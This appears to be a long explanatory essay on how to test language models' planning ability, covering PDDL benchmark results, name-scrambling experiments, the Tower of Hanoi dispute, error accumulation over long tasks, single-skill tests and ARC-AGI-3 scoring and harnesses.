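| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini solved only 11 more of the ordinary problems than Scorpion Maidu, a lead of three percentage points, and each model had a single attempt. The lead also depends on the mix of domains, since Scorpion Maidu would be ahead by 211 to 201 without Childsnack. I would not read the totals as proof that Gemini is the better planner, and the differences within domains are more informative. Gemini solved nearly twice as many Childsnack problems as Scorpion Maidu but about half as many Rovers problems, in which planetary rovers collect samples and send back data. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well in domains with repetitive action patterns, such as Childsnack and Spanner.

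The old conclusion that language models cannot plan no longer holds. GPT-5 found a valid 1,729-step plan for a Miconic problem, and a model that only imitated the look of a plan would not produce hundreds of consecutive actions that a validator accepts.

Stronger models have appeared since. *MindTopo* (September 2026) tests reasoning about properties such as enclosure, order and knots, and includes planning tasks, though not in PDDL. GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% on these tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol 19.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.2%. This gap suggests that newer models would also beat Gemini's 245, but the formats differ too much to say by how much. Results on PDDL may not carry over to other planning tasks, since Gemini rivals the best planning programs on PDDL but solved almost none of the *MindTopo* planning problems. On the easy ones, GPT-6 Astra reached 81.9% and people 99.9%.

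### What changing the names reveals

Corrêa and colleagues replaced every action, property and object name with a random string. The number of problems solved fell for every model that had solved any:

| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
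| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

Researchers interpret such drops differently. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) takes them as confirmation that recent progress rests on knowledge of the world rather than symbolic search. This is a reasonable interpretation of the result for GPT-4.1, which solved no problems once the names carried no information. It fits Gemini 3.1 Pro poorly, because that model still solved 231 such problems. Meaningful names clearly help, but the best models can plan without them.

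A lower score on the disguised problems also doesn't necessarily mean that a model plans less well. Random strings are harder to read and copy correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on these problems and sometimes reached its token limit, which may have caused some of its failures.

The disguise may also fail to hide which domain a problem comes from. Gemini's reasoning tokens show that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Recognising a domain could let a model recall a known method for it, and perhaps restore the familiar names. If recognition kept Gemini's score up, the number of problems it solved should have fallen less in the domains it recognised.

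Gemini's total fell from 104 to 97 in the four recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the other four, a loss of seven problems in each group (6.7% and 5.0%). So recognition does not explain why the disguise lowered Gemini's score so little.

The comparison is too coarse to show more than that. The recognised group's total combines a loss of seven in Floortile with a gain of four in Transport, and a gain from scrambling the names is probably luck. The domains also differ in many ways besides whether Gemini recognised them, and a model may recognise a domain without writing that it has.

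The comparison also doesn't rule out recall. If Gemini had learned a method for Blocksworld in training, it could have used it on both the ordinary and the disguised problems, and the difference between the two scores would not reveal this. It often used the textbook method of first putting every block on the table. A model can't recite a stored plan for a fresh problem, but it can still apply a stored method. Whether that should count against the model depends on what is being claimed about its ability. A person who applies a known method is still planning, but hasn't shown that they could invent one.

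Models can also undo a disguise when asked. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini solved 60% of the disguised problems in one task, and 98% when it first translated the names back into meaningful ones, so its difficulty was mostly with the vocabulary. Vocabulary was only a small part of GPT-4's difficulty. When Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati gave it the translation from Mystery Blocksworld back to the ordinary names, it still solved only 10% of the problems.

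Renaming can also be gradual. Debnath and colleagues took 40 small Blocksworld problems and replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the action and property names with meaningless tokens. The shortest plans stayed the same length throughout, so only the vocabulary could account for a change in success:

| Names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
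| 100% | 40.0% |

The fall from 67.5% to 40.0% is a difference of 11 problems out of 40. Their 95% confidence intervals, 52% to 80% and 26% to 55%, overlap slightly, and the small rise in the last row is a single problem. The overall effect is probably real, but 40 problems are too few to show whether success falls steadily or drops sharply at some point. The model produced more malformed and impossible actions but never refused to answer.

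In 2026, the renaming experiment in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* can't support the paper's general opening claim that language models perform poorly on classical planning. It tested only Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, and limited its output to 2,048 tokens, about a thirtieth of Gemini 3.1 Pro's limit for reasoning alone in the Corrêa study. Gemini solved 34 of 45 Blocksworld problems there, from a set with up to 477 blocks. The problems in the renaming experiment had at most eight. The experiment is better evidence about the effect of names than about planning ability, and it would be worth repeating with a current model.

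### Cost, shortest plans, time and quantities

A count of solved problems doesn't measure the time, hardware or money used to solve them. The planning programs in the Corrêa study run on one processor core and typically finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory. In 2024, o1-preview cost $42 per 100 small Blocksworld problems and took about 40 seconds for each. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second for each on a personal computer, at almost no cost. Jendrik Seipp, who worked on the Corrêa study, writes in an abstract for ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that using a language model as the planner is still rarely the best choice.

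The Corrêa study accepted any valid plan. When length matters, testers can use the planning competition's quality score, which *GenePlan* (2026) also uses. Applied to length, the score divides the number of actions in a reference plan, ideally the shortest possible, by the number in the system's plan. If the shortest plan has six actions and the system's plan has eight, the system scores 6/8, or 0.75.

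Corrêa and colleagues say that planning programs still have a decisive advantage at finding shortest plans. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, report an exception. They designed Blocksworld problems in which a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

shortest length = 2 × (blocks covering the target blocks) + 2 × (number of target blocks − 1)

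Moving each block that covers a target block to the table takes two actions, and so does stacking each target block except the lowest. In one problem with 50 blocks, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 target blocks. The planning program LAMA failed or gave increasingly long plans on problems with more than about 25 target blocks, and a program that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the problems. Gemini 3 Pro also solved many problems after the researchers rewrote them as operations on a graph, with no mention of blocks or a table, although it began to fail on smaller problems than before.

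This is impressive, but it does not overturn the general advantage of planning programs. The programs had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in the Corrêa study. The problems also split into independent parts, so clearing one tower never affected another. A short program written for these problems could solve all of them by following the formula, whereas general planning programs have to search. When the researchers put two target blocks in each tower, so that the parts interacted, Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share with shortest plans fell from 21% to 10%. Even the 21% is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that Gemini's valid plans for the simpler problems stay on the optimal line.

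The Corrêa study also does not use the PDDL extensions that represent time and quantities. In real deliveries, a truck takes hours to arrive and holds only so many packages, and two trucks can drive at once. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did include numerical limits on how much traffic a server can take. GPT-4o had the best result across their five domains, solving 31 of 40 solvable problems. The researchers deliberately tested only older models that do not use long reasoning, so this is weak evidence of how well current models handle quantities.

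## Finding which step of planning failed

A validator identifies the first action in a plan to fail, but not why the system wrote it. The system may have chosen badly, or it may have lost track of the state and written an action that suited a position that no longer existed. It may also have known what to do but made a mistake while writing out a long list, or reached a length limit. Only a bad choice is clearly a failure to plan, so a tester who can't tell these causes apart may misjudge the system's planning ability.

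In 2025, researchers argued over how to tell which step of planning had failed, using a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs sits on the first of three pegs in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a disc on a smaller one. To move the largest disc, the solver must first move all the others to the middle peg, then move them again onto the largest. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n discs need at least 2^n − 1 moves. Eight discs need 255, ten need 1,023 and twenty need 1,048,575.

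### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The argument began with *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) that tested models that reason before answering on this puzzle and three others. The researchers collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens and checked every move with a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle nearly every time, but the models began to fail at seven or eight discs, and their success rate fell to almost zero with a few more. Past that point they wrote fewer reasoning tokens, although they had plenty left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. The researchers concluded that the models lack problem-solving abilities that generalise to harder problems.

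Lawsen (2025) blamed the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a 12-disc solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disc solution takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. Some models also stopped on purpose, writing that the pattern continued and that they were stopping to keep the answer short.

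The objection about length holds for 13 discs or more, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes from a revised version. It doesn't explain the failures at eight discs, where the full solution takes about 2,550 tokens. In a corrected reply, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early by choice. But stopping early would leave a short list of correct moves, and the simulator found wrong ones. The first error typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight discs, and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten.

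Two later experiments also count against the length explanation. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no answer for up to eight discs reached the limit of 30,000 tokens, so something else caused most of the failures. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed at around eight discs.

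Lawsen was right about another of the puzzles, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple study included such cases and counted them as failures. The revised version leaves them out, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that most models had already failed with three pairs, a case that takes only 11 moves.

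When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable river-crossing puzzles, it had little trouble with three pairs but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. It reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. A boat that size lets one pair ferry all the others across, one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs but very little planning.

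Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and nearly all the answers were correct, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that the models could write the textbook method as code, but not that they could follow it to list the moves without running the code.

The Apple study found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, mainly in carrying out a long procedure. If a model fails at the same point even when given the algorithm, not knowing the algorithm can't be the only problem. The limit was not fundamental, since GPT-5 later wrote the valid 1,729-step plan described in the previous section.

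### How errors add up

Even a very accurate model will usually fail if the task is long enough and a single mistake ruins it. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all of n moves are right with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to get the number of steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to s:

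number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per move | Moves until the chance falls to 50% | Chance of 1,023 correct moves (10 discs) | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves (20 discs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 693 | 36% | practically zero |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% | practically zero |
| 99.9999% | 693,147 | 99.9% | 35% |

A model whose accuracy on single moves rises from 99% to 99.9% has gained less than one percentage point, but it can make ten times as many moves, on average, before its first error. A sharp fall in success as puzzles get larger is therefore not enough to show that a model has stopped understanding them.

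In the Apple study, though, a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. A model that typically makes its first mistake around move 40 has an error rate of roughly 2% per move. At that rate, it would solve the 31-move puzzle with five discs only about half the time, but Claude almost always solved it. Its error rate per move must have been higher on the larger puzzles.

In November 2025 a system called MAKER solved the 20-disc puzzle without error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues describe it in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They built it from gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason before answering. Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next call.

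MAKER asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it has three more votes than any other. It also throws away answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model was wrong about 10% of the time when it rambled, compared with something like one time in a thousand otherwise. If there is only one competing wrong answer and errors are independent, the chance that a lead of k votes picks the right move is:

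pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 99.9% and k = 3, the vote is wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is 99.9%.

MAKER executed the plan impressively but didn't have to find it, as its designers acknowledge. Its result also helps to explain the earlier failures. The Apple study supplied the algorithm but required one long answer, while Gemini gave short answers but wasn't given a strategy. MAKER had a strategy and gave short answers, and its error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of discs grew. The models differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

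Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gets a move right 40% of the time, the same formula gives a 23% chance of choosing the right move when the winner needs a three-vote lead, and 2% when it needs a ten-vote lead. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such moves in Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which red and blue checkers must swap sides along a row. OpenAI's o4-mini got most moves right nearly every time but got a few wrong more than half the time. With 13 checkers of each colour, a puzzle of 195 moves, voting on single moves never produced a complete solution. When the votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model work out eight moves ahead from the current and previous positions and voted on those results, which raised success to 76%.

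Testers can usefully repeat the failed move many times on its own to see how often the error recurs. An occasional error suggests a slip, while a persistent one suggests that the model can't reliably handle that position.

### Testing execution alone

Sinha and colleagues removed planning from their test. They gave the model a dictionary that assigns a number to each of several five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. If "river" is 14 and "chair" is −6, the correct answers after those two words are 14 and 8. The model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), so it only has to look up the numbers and add them.

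All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first word. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of each model's earlier answers to control how many were wrong. With a fully correct record, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors they made, even though the scoring counted only whether the latest addition was right. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. A tester can use the same method on other tasks by correcting the record and checking whether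 the model recovers.

The researchers also gave models long lists of words all at once and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent, that is about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini. These models are from 2025. Addition is an easy case because the numbers can be added in any order, whereas each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the position produced by earlier moves.

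In puzzles like that, execution has two parts: choosing the move that the strategy prescribes and working out the new position. Pushkin and Abbé gave o4-mini the strategy and examined the two parts separately. In the Tower of Hanoi, most errors were wrong moves. In Checkers Jumping, the model usually chose the right move but then wrote down the wrong position, often omitting one red checker from a long row. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that identical checkers are hard to copy accurately and suggest numbering them, as the discs already are. If numbering removed the errors, that would confirm their suspicion.

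### Testing single skills

Most planning problems don't come with a strategy, so testers also need to examine the skills that go into finding one. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests eight of these skills with open questions about problems from 13 planning domains. The table illustrates each skill with the problem of getting a package from Paris to London by truck. The scores are for Qwen3.5-27B, a much newer model, and come from *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

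| Skill | What the model has to do | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Find the first impossible action in a plan | 93.1% |
| Progression | List everything that loading the package changes | 76.2% |
| Reachability | Name a fact that can never become true, or answer that there is none | 56.9% |
| Landmarks | Name a fact that must become true in every plan, such as the package being on the truck | 53.8% |
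| Applicability | List every action that is possible now | 39.2% |
| Action reachability | Name an action that can never become possible, or answer that there is none | 6.9% |
| Justification | Remove unnecessary actions from a plan | – |
| Next action | Choose an action that brings the goal closer | – |

The low scores that Kokel and colleagues report come from older models. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, scored 89% on progression, 80% on next action and at most 66% on the other tasks. The smaller o1-mini beat it only on validation, with 78%. In the 2026 conference version, Kokel and colleagues still conclude that "current frontier" models are far from reasoning reliably about planning, but results from these older models can no longer support that conclusion.

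They also write that the models lack even the basic ability to identify which actions are possible. The scoring is too strict to support that conclusion, because a list with one missing or extra action counts as entirely wrong. A model that judges each of eight possible actions correctly 89% of the time would produce a correct list only about 39% of the time.

Huang and colleagues used the same questions to test whether planning is one ability or several. They tested 11 open models of up to 27 billion parameters, with and without reasoning, and compared statistical models of the answers. The simplest one gives each system a single ability and each question a single difficulty. The best-fitting one has two abilities and multiplies the chances of success on each, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. For example, a system with a 90% chance on one part of a question and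 a 10% chance on the other has only a 9% chance of getting the question right.

One paper distinguishes operational reasoning, which is judging single actions and their immediate effects, from structural enumeration, which is judging what can be reached at all. Larger models, and models that reasoned before answering, were much better at operational reasoning but hardly any better at structural enumeration.

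One example asks for an action that can never become possible. One correct answer is to unload a package from a plane at a place with no airport. The model instead answered with a flight between two airports, which was possible immediately. It had inferred which places were airports from where the plane was parked, and its output included a note to check for others, but it never checked.

There is decent evidence for two abilities, but it is less clear what they are. The two-ability version correctly predicted 86.1% of held-out answers, a small gain over the one-ability version's 84.7%. Some of the difficulty also comes from having to produce an answer rather than recognise one. When asked for an action that could never become possible, models picked correctly from four choices 69% of the time, but came up with a correct answer unaided only about 3% of the time.

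If a model fails because it can't list what can be reached, giving it the list should fix the problem. A complete list raised Qwen3.5-27B's reachability score from 56.9% to 70.0%, but its action reachability score rose only from 6.9% to 10.0%, and its landmarks score fell from 53.8% to 52.3%. The researchers shortened or summarised very long lists, which may have limited the benefit. Still, the model failed at action reachability 90% of the time with the list in its prompt, so it must have some other difficulty as well.

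Huang and colleagues did not test proprietary models such as GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, so their finding that size doesn't help with structural enumeration applies only to fairly small models. The best models now write valid plans with hundreds of steps, and they may well do better on structural enumeration too.

### Matching symptoms to causes

Before using this table, a tester should confirm with a planning program or a proof that the problem has a solution.

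| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Every move is valid, but the answer ends at the token limit | Cut-off answer | Raise the limit, or ask for the remaining moves from the last position |
| Every move is valid, but the answer ends early with a remark that the pattern continues | Deliberate shortening | Ask for the rest explicitly |
| A move is impossible in the real position but possible in the one the model describes | Lost track of the state | Supply the position and the move, and ask only for the new position |
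| Moves are possible but go in circles or lead to a dead end | Bad choice of actions | Supply the correct position and ask only for the next move, with and without the strategy |
| Errors occur in different places each time, and the model gets those moves right on their own | Slips in a long output | Ask for one move per call and check whether the errors become rarer |
| Errors multiply after the first one | Influence of earlier mistakes | Correct the record and check whether accuracy recovers |
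| The same move is wrong in most repeats | A specific weakness that voting won't fix | Test the skills that the move requires one at a time |

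## Testing an agent in an unfamiliar world without words

Unlike the tests in the previous two sections, ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small video games, doesn't give the model the rules or the goal in writing. An agent sees a coloured grid, tries an action and sees what changes. It has to figure out how the game works and what counts as winning before it can plan. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, launched the games in March 2026 and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

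Because the games contain no words, a chatbot, a person and a program never trained on language can all play them and get scores on the same scale. But a failure is harder to interpret than an invalid PDDL plan, because the agent may have planned badly, misread the grid, misunderstood the rules or forgotten what it had learned.

### The games

At each turn the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. The agent has up to seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Only actions in the game count towards the score, and the agent can do any amount of reasoning or computation before each one.

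The designers allowed only ideas that people grasp without schooling, such as that objects persist, fall, block one another or chase something. They ruled out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". In a game called ls20, the arrow keys move a block around a maze. Stepping on a small plus sign changes a symbol at the edge of the screen, and the player has to make that symbol match the one in a box before entering the box. Nobody tells the player these rules. A language model gets only a few general sentences explaining that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to reply.

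Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The designers also wanted practice on one game to be of little use in the next. To check this, they asked whether a single program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate programs have 100 lines each, a joint program of 100 lines or fewer means the games share most of their logic and are probably too similar. This check compares the games only with one another, so it can't show whether any of them resembles an existing game outside the set.

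The designers also tested the games with a program that chose actions at random for up to a million steps, and required that it never beat any level after the first. They mapped levels as networks, with a node for each state and an arrow for each action, to calculate or bound the chance of winning by luck. They set the limit at 1 in 10,000. The first level of ls20 is well above that, at 1 in 355, but the designers accept lucky wins on first levels. Beating later levels is therefore good evidence that an agent has learned something about the game.

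The Foundation published 25 of the games. It uses another 55 to test commercial models. These are only semi-private, because the models' developers could see the games when their servers process them. A further 55 are fully private and kept for a contest. The public games are easier and use different mechanics, so scores on different sets are not comparable. Public scores are also easy to fake. The Foundation demonstrated this by releasing a program that replays recorded human moves and gets 100% on the public games.

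### How the scoring works

The score measures action efficiency, which is how few actions an agent needs compared with a human baseline. The current formula, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, is:

level score = (human baseline actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

For a level on which the human baseline is 10 actions, it gives these scores:

| Agent's actions | Level score |
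|---|---|
| 5 | 115% (the maximum) |
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

The last row can't occur in an official run under the rules in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. To save money, the Foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions. An agent that needs 100 actions would therefore stop at 50 and get nothing for the level, which lowers its score for that level by only one percentage point.

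Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error heavily. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, instead of the 50% it would get without squaring. A brute-force program called StochasticGoose won a preview contest in 2025 by learning which actions changed the picture and trying many of them. Its approach failed once the organisers began scoring efficiency, according to Tim Scarfe, who interviewed the team behind the program.

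A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a game with six levels the weights add up to 21, so an agent that matches the human baseline on the first four levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 21, or 48%. Playing those four levels faster than people wouldn't raise the score, because it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The total score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

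Very different agents can get the same total score. A score of 50% could come from an agent that beats half the games at human efficiency and completes no levels in the rest, or from one that beats every game with 41% more actions than the baseline. The second agent is far better at handling a new game, so testers should report the levels completed and the actions used as well as the combined score.

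### What the human baseline means

The Foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to play, usually about ten per game. Each player had one attempt at a game they had never seen. A game qualified if at least two people finished all its levels.

The often-repeated claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that a few people solved each one. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the figures for the public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. These figures contradict Alberto's statement in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%.

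The Foundation changed the baseline within weeks of the launch, so descriptions of it differ. Launch coverage, such as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, gives the original rule, the second-best of ten players. The paper's version of 20 April 2026 uses the upper median of the players who completed the level, which is the third-best if four or five did. The Foundation made the change because, in at least one level, a lucky early choice could set a standard that later players had little chance of matching.

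It also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, so that strong play on most levels can make up for one weak level. Suppose an agent takes 10% fewer actions than the baseline on the first five levels of a six-level game and twice the baseline number on the sixth. It would score (15 × 100% + 6 × 25%) / 21, or 79%, under the old maximum and 89% under the new one. The two changes together raised typical scores by only about half a percentage point, so they explain almost none of the later rise.

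In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 objects that the baseline leaves out everyone who gave up and that the maximum hides superhuman play. Both points are correct. Only two of the 14 people who tried finished the last level of bp35, so its baseline is the slower one's action count. That is a much higher standard than the word "median" suggests. An agent reaches the maximum score by taking about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. One that takes only half as many gets no extra credit, so the score can't show how far a system has surpassed people.

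### From below 1% to 100%

At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro rivals the best planning programs on PDDL problems, which state the rules, but it scored only 0.40% on this test, where it had to discover them.

These scores are from the semi-private games. Until the summer, the Foundation published results with its own generic harness. It now also reports results with a "provider adapter", which uses the developer's tools for preserving a model's reasoning between moves.

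| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026) gives the remaining standard scores for the autumn models in *ARC Prize 2026*, using the results the Foundation announced on 4 December. ARC Prize's running list, *Results*, had already shown GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. The list doesn't name the harness, but its figures for the GPT and Gemini models match their adapter scores, so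 the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is probably an adapter score too.

With an adapter, the best models now score too close to the maximum for the test to rank them. The standard harness still separates them, though in a different order, with Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal reports that the Foundation plans a successor, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027.

The December announcement also covered the contest, in which teams submit open-source systems that play the fully private games. Each system has one graphics processor, nine hours for the whole set and no internet (Banwait, 2026, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*). Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. According to the runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, 4,923 teams took part and second place was 1.40 points behind. The leading score at the end of June had been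 1.21%. These systems are built for ARC-AGI-3, so their scores also reflect what their designers knew about the test.

### Choosing the harness

GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary.

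ARC Prize found that, without preserved reasoning, Astra's score rose from 38.6% to 62.7% as the effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before each move, went from medium to maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting in that range. The adapter also reduced the cost at medium effort from $48,090 with the standard harness to $19,285, because a model that plays better makes fewer moves and so needs fewer calls.

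OpenAI had found the same problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, 2026) reports that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 frames. A person needs around 50 actions to finish one level of the game vc33, so a model could lose the start of that level before reaching the end.

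OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, both of which it uses in its own products. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. A later study, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, went further with the same model. Rodionov let it write and run programs, asked it to build a simulation of each game, and had it check the simulation against everything it had seen so far. These are all results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

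| Set-up | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| Official harness | Public | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | Public | 38.3% |
| Coding agent with a checked simulation | Public | about 99% |

The table shows why a score should be reported with its harness and task set. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% on the easier public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. If GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by the same proportion from public to semi-private games as it did with the official harness, its 38.3% would become about 22%. This estimate is crude, and Opus 5 might also have gained from better settings, but it is enough to show that OpenAI's experiment did not establish a lead.

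Chollet distinguishes general settings, which a developer offers to every customer for any task, from a harness built for the benchmark. According to The Decoder, he accepts that companies will use different settings if they report the settings and the cost clearly. This distinction seems right to me, because retaining a model's reasoning gives it no extra information about the games, while a harness that tells it to look for a key and a matching door would give away part of the answer.

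The Foundation has evidence that specialised harnesses work unevenly. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest of the public set. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On bp35 it scored 0% both ways. These results show that an excellent score on one game can be a poor predictor of the score on another. They don't quite show what the *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes, which is that success on games the designers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones, because neither tr87 nor bp35 is among the three games the paper names as targets.

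The Duke harness let the model search its own history by running code, a fairly general idea. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, who worked on the harness, and several co-authors won first place in the paper track of the 2026 contest for a similar approach.

Even a small change in instructions can affect the score. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) altered one instruction for an agent designed for any environment, encouraging it to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A script then told it to carry on. This raised its ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.37 to 7.29 percentage points, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Rodionov then had the script restart failed levels, which the agent already had the information to do itself. This closed 34% to 60% of the remaining gap to an agent built for ARC-AGI-3. The altered instruction also raised costs, so some of its benefit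 may come from more computation.

I would measure planning with the harness that retains reasoning. The people who set the baseline could remember what they had just been thinking, so an agent that can't is taking a different test. The standard harness is still useful for measuring how well a model does with only its own notes. Reporting both scores on the same private games, along with the costs, lets readers see how much of a failure comes from lost memory.

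### Why the agents failed

Replays of ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that early models usually failed before planning became the main difficulty. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation examined 160 replays from the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The Foundation wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

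Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what the action was for. The game cd82 involves turning a bucket and dipping it in paint to copy a picture. By step 4, Opus 4.7 knew that one key turned the bucket, and by step 6 it had seen another key apply the paint, but it never worked out that it could combine the two actions to copy the picture.

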